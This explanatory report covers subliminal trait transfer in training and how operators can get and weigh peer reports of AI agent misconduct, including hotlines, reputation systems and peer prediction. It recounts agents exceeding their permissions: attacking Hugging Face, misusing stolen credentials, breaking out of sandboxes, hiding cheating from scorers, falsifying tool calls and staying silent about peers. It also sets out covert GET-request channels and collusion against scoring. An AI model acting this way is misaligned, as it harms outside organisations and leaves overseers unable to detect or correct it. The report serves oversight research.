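Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the teacher's instruction has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, and that the student learns to make a similar addition. Others attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

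### What a content filter can miss

A filter can remove every mention of cats from the training data and still let through a preference for cats. To find out what carried the preference, Tang and colleagues took the first number from each of 10,000 of the teacher's answers and counted how often each number occurred. They then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any information in their order. These sequences still kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

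In such a case, a reviewer could read every sequence and find nothing wrong, because the preference is in the frequencies across the whole set. Comparing these frequencies with those of an unmodified model might show that something had changed, but probably not what the student would learn. The signal is also not always in the frequencies. In earlier tests on larger models, shuffling the numbers among the answers removed most of the effect, even though it left the overall frequencies unchanged.

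This is a much smaller problem for agents that only read each other's messages. In all these experiments, the student acquired the trait through training that changed its weights, so they are not evidence that an agent can acquire one by reading a list of numbers on a forum. On OpenAI's board, techniques spread as instructions and code, which a reviewer could have read, but might have misunderstood.

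The danger comes when a developer trains a new model on a community's output. Suppose that OpenAI deleted every passage about cheating from the July transcripts and trained another copy of the same model on the rest. The new copy might still become more inclined to cheat, through subliminal learning. It is unclear how likely this is, because Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model behind most of the attack might influence OpenAI's public models, for example by generating training data for them.

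Developers should therefore record which model produced each piece of training data. If they later discover that a model is misaligned, they can remove everything it wrote, including the parts that look harmless. This may be expensive, and it doesn't help if nobody has noticed that a model is misaligned. Choosing a student with a different base model may reduce the risk, but the results for on-policy distillation show that developers can't rely on it.

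The developer also has to test the student, because testing the teacher doesn't show how much of a trait the student will pick up. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference by training them on documents about an animal. Teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where and how the documents expressed the preference. Ideally, the developer would compare the student with a control trained on similar data from a model without the trait.

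Such a test should cover more than the trait the developer suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's. The developer may also need to test later models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output, and found that traits that reached the first student faded only slowly.

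Some researchers are trying to identify the hidden trait directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to describe the effect in words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* looks for the trait in how training changed the student's weights, using the base model to interpret those changes. This could help a developer that no longer has the training data, but not an outside observer, who normally has no access to the weights.

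## Do AI agents report one another's misconduct?

An operator can only use peer reports if agents make them. Stories about agents "blowing the whistle" on each other tend to mix up four different acts. Suppose that an agent sees another agent log in with a stolen password:

- **Noticing** means that the agent recognises the login as misconduct, perhaps only in its written reasoning.
- **Objecting** means that it tells the other agent to stop.
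- **Warning peers** means that it tells other agents what happened.
- **Telling a human** means that it informs the operator, or someone else who can do something about it.

Only the last of these directly brings the misconduct to a person's attention. A monitor could find evidence of the others only by reading the agents' reasoning or messages. An agent can also refuse to take part without doing any of the last three, and then its refusal is no use as a warning.

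### Silence during the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the improvised message board joined the attack. One agent reasoned that the board itself was risky because its task did not tell it to help other agents, but it also worried that keeping a discovery to itself would be unfair to them.

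At most 53 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and some of these may have been busy with other work rather than objecting. Wijk and colleagues describe one clear refusal, by an agent that suspected a peer of using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious datasets. It called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it, but the reasoning they quote includes no plan to warn anyone.

Another agent refused only part of the attack. It had a key that could restart or delete servers running at Hugging Face, and decided that doing either would be a serious ethical risk. As far as the investigators know, it left the servers alone, but it kept using credentials it had no right to.

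In one case, ethical concerns stopped a plan. The agents had broken into another organisation's sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, and one of them found that it gave access to email credentials. The agent considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this could look like social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent that received the request also had ethical concerns, and the agents did not pursue the idea. Agents on the board could therefore restrain one another, but in this case the restraint applied only to one way of getting the data, not to the attack as a whole.

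There is very little evidence that agents wanted to tell a human. The investigators confirmed only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* quotes George Ingebretsen as saying that five or six agents considered making a report and none did. He compared this with "thousands" of agents, but only about 1,200 used the board, so at most about one in 200 is known to have considered it. The true number may be higher, since the AI reviewers that searched the transcripts missed other things.

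The agents may have stayed silent partly because they lacked the opportunity to report misconduct. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and it is not clear that they had a permitted way to contact a person during a run. An agent could have sent a report using the email credentials in the sandbox, but that would also have broken the rules, and an agent scrupulous enough to refuse the attack might have refused to do that too.

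### Objections that protected the cheating

The same agents complained readily when someone broke the board's own rules. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, or "VETO" to block a plan, and shared files often had an "owner". One agent found that somebody had changed a code repository despite its HOLD. It thought the culprit must be reckless or malicious, and planned to restore the files and post a VETO. Another agent saw many of its peers violating a HOLD but decided to follow it anyway.

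Agents also reported their own mistakes to the board. Some had set up scripts to reveal what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer, and accidentally triggered them during testing. They then apologised and explained that the messages were false alarms.

One team, whose purpose was to cheat, was especially careful about its own rules. Its members had built an easier version of a program they were supposed to break into, and only one agent, the owner, was allowed to change the shared copy. When the copy disappeared and the owner did not respond, another agent looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and uploaded a new copy only after nobody did. The owner later thanked the agent for this.

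These rules did not always work. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, and went ahead when none replied in time.

Some agents seem to have treated the board's rules as a substitute for OpenAI's. One had gained access to credentials for a cloud computing service. It noted that its peers had placed no HOLDs on them and that the board did not prohibit their use, and apparently took this as permission to find out what it could open with them.

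Agents also shielded one another from detection. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their task, because they believed the scorer would find it in the newcomers' transcripts and fail them. They shared code for falsifying tool calls for a similar reason.

A monitor that treated every objection or warning as a sign of good conduct would therefore have been badly misled. It would need to check whether the agent was defending the operator's rules or the group's.

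### Objectors in a Google DeepMind study

A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 had a much more encouraging result, although this account rests on press reports. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. After one agent found a way to cheat, 14 agents cheated, 24 objected or reported it, and 62 never noticed. About 63 per cent of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating therefore opposed it. The press reports don't break down the 24 responses by type, but they describe both warnings to peers and complaints intended for humans. For example, one agent messaged three others and filed bug reports, and another posted a public warning. Nobody read the complaints channel during the run, so the researchers saw the complaints only afterwards. The objectors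 also had no power to remove false proofs or penalise the agents that submitted them (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*).

Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* quotes the lead author, Davide Paglieri, as saying that more and more agents joined the "resistance" after one complained publicly. Many of the 24 may therefore have been following an example, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not have. The difference has other possible explanations. In the DeepMind study, the first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed that problem permanently, so each successful cheat took a problem away from the honest agents. On OpenAI's board, agents expected a successful cheat to help them all. DeepMind's agents also had a channel they believed led to the organisers, and they ran on a different model. The researchers set out to study collaboration,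 not reporting, so the result doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### Do agents enforce norms on Moltbook?

Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about whether agents enforce norms. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents actively uphold them, while Zerhoudi and colleagues partly blame the forum's harmful content on a lack of enforcement. They were looking for different things:

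| | Feng and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of enforcement | Posts complaining about minting | Downvotes and comments that argue against a post |
| Data | 886 posts that discuss minting, from 90 communities | 6.7 million comments from across the forum |
| Result | 305 posts were complaints | 1,084 comments had a downvote, and 0.01 per cent of the links between comments and posts were conflicts |

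Feng and colleagues studied reactions to February's wave of token-minting posts. In 160 communities that had at least 100 posts and were not about tokens or similar subjects, they looked for posts that discussed minting in ordinary language. A language model sorted these posts into strong complaints, mild complaints and neutral remarks. There were 217 strong complaints and 88 mild ones. One strong complaint was that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam" (mbc-20 is the token system).

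Minting posts appeared in 47 of the 160 communities, and agents complained about minting in 21 of those 47, or 45 per cent. The researchers report 70 per cent because they count only the 30 affected communities in which agents discussed minting at all. Agents also complained in 30 of the 113 communities that had no minting posts. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is enforcement across community boundaries. It could also be annoyance, since an agent that sees posts from many communities in its feed may complain about them wherever it posts.

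The complaints were also few compared with the nearly 600,000 minting posts in the dataset, about 2,000 for every complaint. That comparison is a little unfair, because some minting posts were in communities that welcomed them, and the researchers counted identical complaints only once. Still, 305 posts probably did little to enforce a norm on a forum of that size.

The complaints are good evidence that some agents noticed the spam and told their peers about it. They are weaker evidence that agents objected directly to the offenders, because the researchers counted separate posts about minting, not replies to the agents doing it. The study also did not test whether anyone minted less after a complaint. Operators may not have considered minting misconduct, since many of them probably wanted their agents to do it.

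Downvotes would be a clearer sanction, but agents on Moltbook rarely vote on comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes. That leaves about 180,000 comments with at least one upvote, compared with 1,084 with a downvote. The researchers say that downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of votes on Reddit. The Moltbook figures count comments and the Reddit figure counts votes, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

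Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure for conflict is more doubtful as a measure of objections. They used a program that classifies how a comment relates to the argument of the post above it, and it found no such relation in 64.6 per cent of cases. A comment that says only "stop spamming" is an objection, but the program might not recognise it as an argument against the post. Even under posts that weren't hostile, the share of comments that Feng and colleagues classed as hostile is 360 times the share that Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as conflict. Hostility and argument are different, but a gap this large suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of measure.

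Manik and Wang, whom Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite, reached a more favourable conclusion from a study of 39,026 Moltbook posts. About 18 per cent of the posts contained language that encouraged others to act, but few replies were toxic, which Manik and Wang interpreted as a sign that agents regulate themselves. This is weak evidence, because a forum where agents ignore one another would also have few toxic replies.

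The two main studies are therefore compatible. Some agents complain about unwanted behaviour, mostly to no one in particular, but almost none use the platform's tools for discouraging it. Neither study shows agents telling a human about it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice from Moltbook, such as to upvote good posts or stay on topic, until it became an explicit step in their checklist. If the same is true of reporting, which the study did not test, a regular step such as "check whether anything you saw today should go to the operator" might work better than a sentence in a long set of background rules.

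### Two hotlines for agents

In September 2026, the press covered two hotlines that agents can use to report one another. According to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026), they followed a series of incidents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research and one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, created the AI Contact Hotline. It is for agents with very limited internet access, often those that can read web pages but cannot submit anything to them.

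An agent reads a web page by sending a GET request, which contains the page's address. According to Cadena 3, an agent can contact Greenblatt's hotline by writing its message into the address. The hotline's server receives the message as part of the request, even though the agent has technically only asked to read a page. Agents can also hold a conversation this way.

Greenblatt gives the address in his profile on an online forum and asks humans not to use it. The profile also lists his public encryption keys, which an agent could use to send a message that only he can read. The same keys are on the hotline's site, and he warns readers not to trust the keys if the two sets don't match, which offers some protection against a fake hotline.

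The other service, AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with unrestricted internet access. According to Diario Popular, it uses POST requests, which carry data in the body of the request instead of in the address. The site provides a one-line command that an agent can run without a browser or email account. Agents can choose to make their reports public, and humans can file reports too.

Greenblatt's hotline uses the same kind of gap that let agents write on DseWiki, where they could post messages through GET requests meant for reading. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, before the main message board existed. They requested pages with invented names from a software hosting service, and other agents could read those names in the package store's cache. An operator has good reason to close such gaps, because an agent can use them to send out private data as easily as a complaint. But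 closing them would also block the hotline, unless the operator made an exception for its address.

In the July incident, neither hotline would have been much use to an agent that followed its rules, because the agents could reach the wider internet only by misusing the package store and, later, the hacked sandbox. An agent also has to know that a hotline exists. It might find the address in its training data or through a search, but an operator that wants agents to use a hotline would do better to put the address in their instructions.

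An operator may prefer to run its own reporting channel, because a report to an outside hotline could contain passwords, customer data or details of an unreleased product, and the person who receives it may be unable to stop the misconduct. But an outsider may be more willing to publicise a problem that the operator would rather keep quiet. Either way, someone has to read the reports promptly, which did not happen in the DeepMind study.

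Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell University, has a more basic objection. According to РБК-Україна's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту*, he warns that training AI systems to watch one another constantly could lead to total automated surveillance. He would prefer developers to give their systems good examples of collective behaviour and cooperation. His objection applies more to training agents to look for misconduct than to giving them somewhere to report it. The DeepMind agents complained without any instruction to police their peers, so a reporting channel can be useful even if nobody trains agents to be suspicious. Developers can also provide a channel while teaching agents to cooperate. Teaching cooperation may even make a channel more necessary, since OpenAI's agents cooperated very well and some joined the attack partly to help their peers.

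*Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* raises two practical problems. A malicious or faulty agent could flood a hotline with false reports, and rogue agents could learn to block their peers' access to it. Blocking is a realistic concern where agents share a machine or an account. The agents in Anthropic's translation experiment disabled one another's accounts, and an agent could do the same to a peer about to make a report. A channel outside the agents' shared environment would be harder to block.

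The same article describes one joke comparing the hotlines to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and another about an endless loop of robots complaining to other robots. The second joke has a serious point. If agents made thousands of reports, people would probably need AI reviewers to sort them, and those reviewers can make the same sorts of mistakes with reports as with transcripts.

### Measuring the willingness to report

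The number of reports a hotline receives depends partly on how many agents notice misconduct and how many have a way to report it, so it doesn't by itself measure their willingness to report. An operator can separate these factors by planting an offender in a test community and counting how many agents notice the misconduct, how many can report it, and how many do.

Suppose an operator runs this test in two communities of 100 agents, and 5 agents in each report the offender to a human. In one community, the transcripts show that only 10 agents noticed the misconduct, so half of them reported it. The operator could probably get more reports by letting agents see more of one another's work. In the other community, 50 agents noticed and 45 of them told no human, so the operator should find out why. The silent agents may not have known how to report, may have wanted to protect the offender, or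 may have assumed that another agent would report it. The operator might be able to tell which from their written reasoning.

A larger test could investigate why the agents in the DeepMind study behaved so differently from those on OpenAI's board. The operator would use the same model throughout and assign groups at random to one of four conditions:

| | Cheating takes rewards from honest agents | Cheating helps every agent |
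|---|---|---|
| Agents have a channel to a human | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Agents have no channel to a human | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If agents objected much more often in groups 1 and 3 than in groups 2 and 4, that would suggest that they object mainly when they have something to lose. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether having something to lose also affects how often they tell a human. In groups 3 and 4, the operator could still count how many agents wrote that they wanted to tell someone. Each condition would need several groups, because agents in the same group influence one another and one public complaint could change the result for the whole group. The operator should also include some groups with no offender, to see how often agents make false reports.

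An agent that suspects researchers are testing it may be more willing to report a peer than it would be in ordinary work. The Next Web reports that one of DeepMind's agents guessed that the problems were there to test for exploitation and alignment. The operator could search the transcripts for such suspicions and compare the agents that expressed them with those that did not, though some agents may suspect a test without writing it down.

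Even a low reporting rate could be useful in a large community, because one report may be enough to make a person investigate. If n agents notice the misconduct and each independently has a probability p of telling a human, then:

probability of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent that witnesses misconduct has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent with 10 witnesses and 98 per cent with 200. This assumes that the agents decide independently, but copies of one model that read the same messages may all stay silent for the same reason.

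## When can a peer report be trusted?

Agents can stay silent about real misconduct or accuse an agent that has done nothing wrong. An operator can reduce either error by changing how many reports it needs before it acts, but this usually makes the other error more common. How well reports work also depends on how independently the agents judge.

### Ten witnesses that decide alike

Suppose ten agents see another agent misuse a password, and each has a 30 per cent chance of telling a human. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If they always make the same decision, the chance is 30 per cent, the same as with one witness.

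There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13 and 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for which company had made each model.

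Their hiring simulation is closer to the problem of silence, because an applicant needs only one interested firm, just as an operator may need only one report. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

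Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each judge 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases correctly, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If they actually agree in 91 per cent of cases, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

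Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 models. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. An agent may therefore be especially likely to miss faults in a peer that runs on a similar model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong about 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Even when the nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli used a standard formula from survey research to calculate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

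effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. Using only one model from each family did not help. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

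Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used tasks closer to a monitor's work, such as checking facts and finding faulty code. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Repeated runs of one model were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and letting a model vote three times brought almost no benefit. Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. (Li and Hai estimated the correlation between the judgements underlying the votes, so their figures are not directly comparable with Kohli's.)

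These studies tested whether models give the same wrong answers, which is only indirect evidence that agents would stay silent together. Copies of one model can also behave differently after reading different messages, as the copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the DeepMind study. Witnesses' decisions to report are probably neither fully independent nor identical. If the ten witnesses all made the same decision in 39 per cent of cases and decided independently in the rest, the correlation between any two would be 0.39, as it was for Kohli's judges, and at least one report would arrive in about 71 per cent of cases.

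An operator could vary both the witnesses' models and their instructions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research on people in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped more when the person reconsidered the question from a different premise. It is unclear how much this would help with agents. Rewording the question for all nine of Kohli's judges hardly changed the correlation, but Kohli did not test giving each judge a different version.

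### A hundred peers that can each be wrong

In a large community, even careful agents can produce many false accusations. Suppose that 100 peers could report an innocent agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake. If one report is enough to flag the agent, the chance of a false flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If the operator waits for three reports, the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

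The higher threshold also misses more misconduct. The table combines this example with the earlier one, in which ten witnesses each had a 30 per cent chance of reporting real misconduct. It leaves out any mistaken reports that a guilty agent might also receive.

| Reports needed for a flag | Innocent agents flagged, if peers judge independently | Innocent agents flagged, if peers all judge alike | Misconduct detected, if witnesses judge independently | Misconduct detected, if witnesses all judge alike |
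|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 97% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 1% | 85% | 30% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% | 62% | 30% |

An operator that requires three reports would miss 38 per cent of the misconduct instead of 3 per cent. It would also miss everything that only one or two agents saw, such as a proposal in a private message.

When all peers judge alike, raising the threshold makes no difference. False flags are rare, but when one occurs, all 100 peers make the same accusation. An operator who treated their agreement as strong evidence would be badly misled.

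Even a threshold of three is too low for automatic punishment. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents misbehave and the independent rates in the table apply. The operator would flag about 6 of the 10 guilty agents and 79 of the 990 innocent ones, so only about 7 per cent of its flags would be correct.

As with other monitors, a single report may be enough if a flag only leads someone to read a transcript, but the operator should require more before disconnecting an agent. Li and Hai's results support setting the threshold according to how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed problem. This reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 13 per cent compared with majority voting. Also accounting for the correlation between models increased the reduction to 16 per cent.

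### Several reports from one source

A threshold also assumes that each report adds new information. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash and invented an emergency in which a named person was threatening to harm the owner. She instructed Ash to tell all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about it on Moltbook. Ash emailed its full mailing list and others, contacting more than 52 agents according to the researchers' logs. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

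Within minutes, people in the study were asking about the message. If three of the agents that received it had filed reports, the accusation would have met a threshold of three reports, even though one impersonator had made it up. Ash was a compromised agent in this case, and the accusation was against a person, but the same method would work against another agent. A reporting form should therefore ask what the agent observed directly and what it heard from others, so that the operator can count observations without counting repeated claims.

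Agents can share a source of error even when each checks a claim. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email. However, they confirmed their owner's identity by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, and an impostor controlling it would have given the same answer. One agent described their agreement as "good redundancy", but both had relied on the same flawed check.

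A specific warning can be much more useful than a general one. When one researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the researcher had started with ordinary conversation, then asked for a list of files, then asked to have one moved. Mira could compare this with its own messages, and said it would stop complying. The researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have remembered it for long.

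On human social media, groups of users sometimes report the same account together to try to get it removed. With agents, one person may be able to do this alone. Reid and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many, for example by registering repeatedly. If new accounts are free, requiring three reports does little to prevent this.

Markets where agents buy and sell services already face this problem. According to *AgentValve* (2026), blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, and a standard protocol for registering agents and recording their reputations lists Sybil manipulation as a security risk. An attacker may not need fake accounts. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which a minority of compromised agents argued so confidently that the others moved towards the answer the attacker wanted.

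### Weighting reports by reputation

Instead of counting every report equally, an operator could give more weight to agents with a good reputation. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, developed a way to calculate such reputations for file-sharing networks, where some users were distributing fake files. Applied to agents, it works like this:

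1. Each agent counts its good and bad experiences with every other agent and subtracts the bad from the good. Negative results become zero.
2. It divides each result by the total, so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1. An agent therefore can't gain influence by giving its friends enormous ratings.
3. The system adds up the trust each agent receives, weighting it by the score of the agent that gives it. It repeats this until the scores settle.
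4. At every round, the system reserves a fixed share of the trust for a few agents that the operator trusts from the start.

If t is an agent's score, c_ji is the share of its trust that agent j gives to agent i, p_i is agent i's share of the reserved trust and a is the fraction reserved, then:

new t_i = (1 − a) × (c_1i × t_1 + … + c_ni × t_n) + a × p_i

In this invented example, A is the only agent that the operator trusts from the start, and a is 0.2. X and Y collude by trusting only each other. C has had a few good experiences with X.

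| Agent | Gives its trust to | Final score |
|---|---|---:|
| A | B (50%), C (50%) | 0.40 |
| B | A (50%), C (50%) | 0.24 |
| C | A (50%), B (40%), X (10%) | 0.26 |
| X | Y (100%) | 0.06 |
| Y | X (100%) | 0.05 |

A joint accusation by X and Y would carry less than half the weight of one from B. Without step 4, the pair would eventually hold all the trust in the community, because C would keep giving them some and they would never give any back. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70 per cent of users were colluding.

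This protection depends on the agents chosen in step 4. Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of them must belong to the colluding group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. This is difficult to ensure if the whole community runs on one model. If A has the same fault as X and Y, it may rate them highly, and the operator's choice of A would then increase their influence.

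The method also assumes that agents that provide good files give honest opinions about others. OpenAI's improvised message board is a strong counterexample. Agents there were often very helpful to one another, but much of what they shared was help with cheating. Ratings based on that help would probably have been high for the agents that organised the cheating, and an agent that refused to take part would have had little chance to earn a high rating.

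EigenTrust is also a poor record of complaints. It changes negative results to zero, so a peer that has caused serious harm looks the same as one the agent has never met. An operator could use its scores to decide whose reports to read first, but would need to record complaints separately.

A newcomer starts without a reputation, which makes fake accounts less useful but can also leave a genuine new witness without influence. Many agents on Moltbook acted only once, so they would not have been able to earn a reputation. An attacker can also behave well until its accounts have good scores and then use them to file false reports.

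More recent systems try to make reputations hard to fake. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated groups of 5 to 10 colluding agents that mostly called on one another's services. A ranking based only on usage gave them far more prominence than one that also considered how well agents did their work. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings based on real payments, using 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million. A provider's rating depended on whether chains of payments connected it to providers that a buyer already trusted. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20 per cent of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method.

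Agents can normally file complaints for free, so this protection wouldn't automatically apply to them. An operator could give more weight to agents with a long history of paid or verified work. That would deter someone from opening hundreds of accounts, but it wouldn't prevent mistaken reports from a group of established agents that share a fault.

### Rewarding reports that others bear out

Peer prediction rewards an agent when its answer helps to predict what other agents will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to language models answering questions. For reports of misconduct, it could work as follows:

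1. Agents A and B each say whether they saw agent C break a rule. Neither sees the other's answer.
2. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability that B will report C.
3. The expert reads A's answer and revises its estimate.
4. The system compares both estimates with what B actually said, and gives A a score.
5. It repeats the process with the roles changed, until every agent has a score.

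The score is:

A's score = ln(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − ln(probability of B's answer before)

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 10 per cent probability that B will report C. The probability rises to 60 per cent if A reports C and falls to about 4 per cent if A reports nothing. If both agents report C, A's score is ln(0.6 / 0.1), or 1.79. If A reports C and B doesn't, the score is ln(0.4 / 0.9), or −0.81.

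The next table gives the average score that A can expect if B is honest and the expert's estimates are right.

| | A reports C | A reports nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| A saw misconduct | 0.75 | −0.46 |
| A saw none | −0.70 | 0.02 |

A does best by telling the truth in both cases, and nobody has to know what C did. Qiu and colleagues prove that each agent does best by being honest if the others are honest and everyone, including the expert, has the same expectations about how the answers are related. If expectations differ, the result still holds approximately for large groups whose members come from the same population.

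The researchers also used rewards from peer prediction to retrain a model that malicious training had made less truthful. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model. The method could still tell honest answers from deceptive ones when the models giving them were more than 100 times larger than the expert, whereas ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. This is encouraging for operators that want a small, trusted model to check larger ones. However, the models were answering questions, not deciding whether to accuse each other.

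Colluding agents can defeat the scoring. If A and B agree to accuse C whatever they see, each can score 1.79 at first, more than twice what an honest witness can expect. An expert that learned the habit would predict the accusation, and their scores would fall towards zero. A and B could avoid this by using a secret signal, such as a shared random number, to decide when to accuse C. Their reports would then predict each other very well without containing any information about C. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only agents that honestly report or distort their own observations without coordinating through a secret signal.

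Identical agents can have the same effect without dishonesty. If two copies of a model both mistake a routine security update for sabotage, their false reports match, so both earn a high score. Copies may easily meet the requirement for shared expectations, but their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

Peer prediction also penalizes an agent for truthfully reporting something that no other agent saw. If only A received a suspicious private message from C, B will honestly say that it saw nothing, and A's score will be −0.81. An operator should therefore seek confirmation of a report only from agents that had a similar opportunity to observe the event.

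Agreement also can't show whether a group uses labels as the operator does. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a related scoring rule, under which an agent that consistently swaps the labels can score as high as one that tells the truth. A group that called every break-in acceptable and every refusal misconduct could therefore score well. The operator can test for this by planting a few cases whose answers it knows. Even if the agents use the labels as the operator does, the reward matters only if it affects what they do, and a misaligned agent may care more about removing a rival than about its score.

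### What must follow a report

A peer report is useful only if someone reads it and has evidence to check. The complaints in the DeepMind study went unread. A useful report would identify the message or command, when it happened, and how the reporting agent knows about it. The recipient could then look for the event in a log that neither the reporting agent nor the reported one could alter.

The recipient must also be able to act, for example by pausing the accused agent or withdrawing its passwords. The people who run an outside hotline may be unable to do this. Many reports will be wrong, so it makes sense to preserve the agent's transcript and start with a step that is easy to reverse.

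Giving this power to an agent without requiring evidence is dangerous. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to follow community rules stored in a document he could edit. He later added a list of "banned members" with invented offences, such as violence and privacy violations. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the Discord server, including other researchers in the study.

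If an agent has affected another organisation, that organisation also needs to know. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, from an alliance of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Companies, not agents, would file the reports, but an agent's warning could alert a company to an incident.

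Members would report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A company would still have to report an incident if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule is sensible because outsiders can verify a break-in much more easily than an agent's beliefs.

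The draft sets these deadlines:

| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days |

Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls and other activity records, along with its identity and permissions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares these records to an aircraft's flight recorder and says the scheme is modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems.

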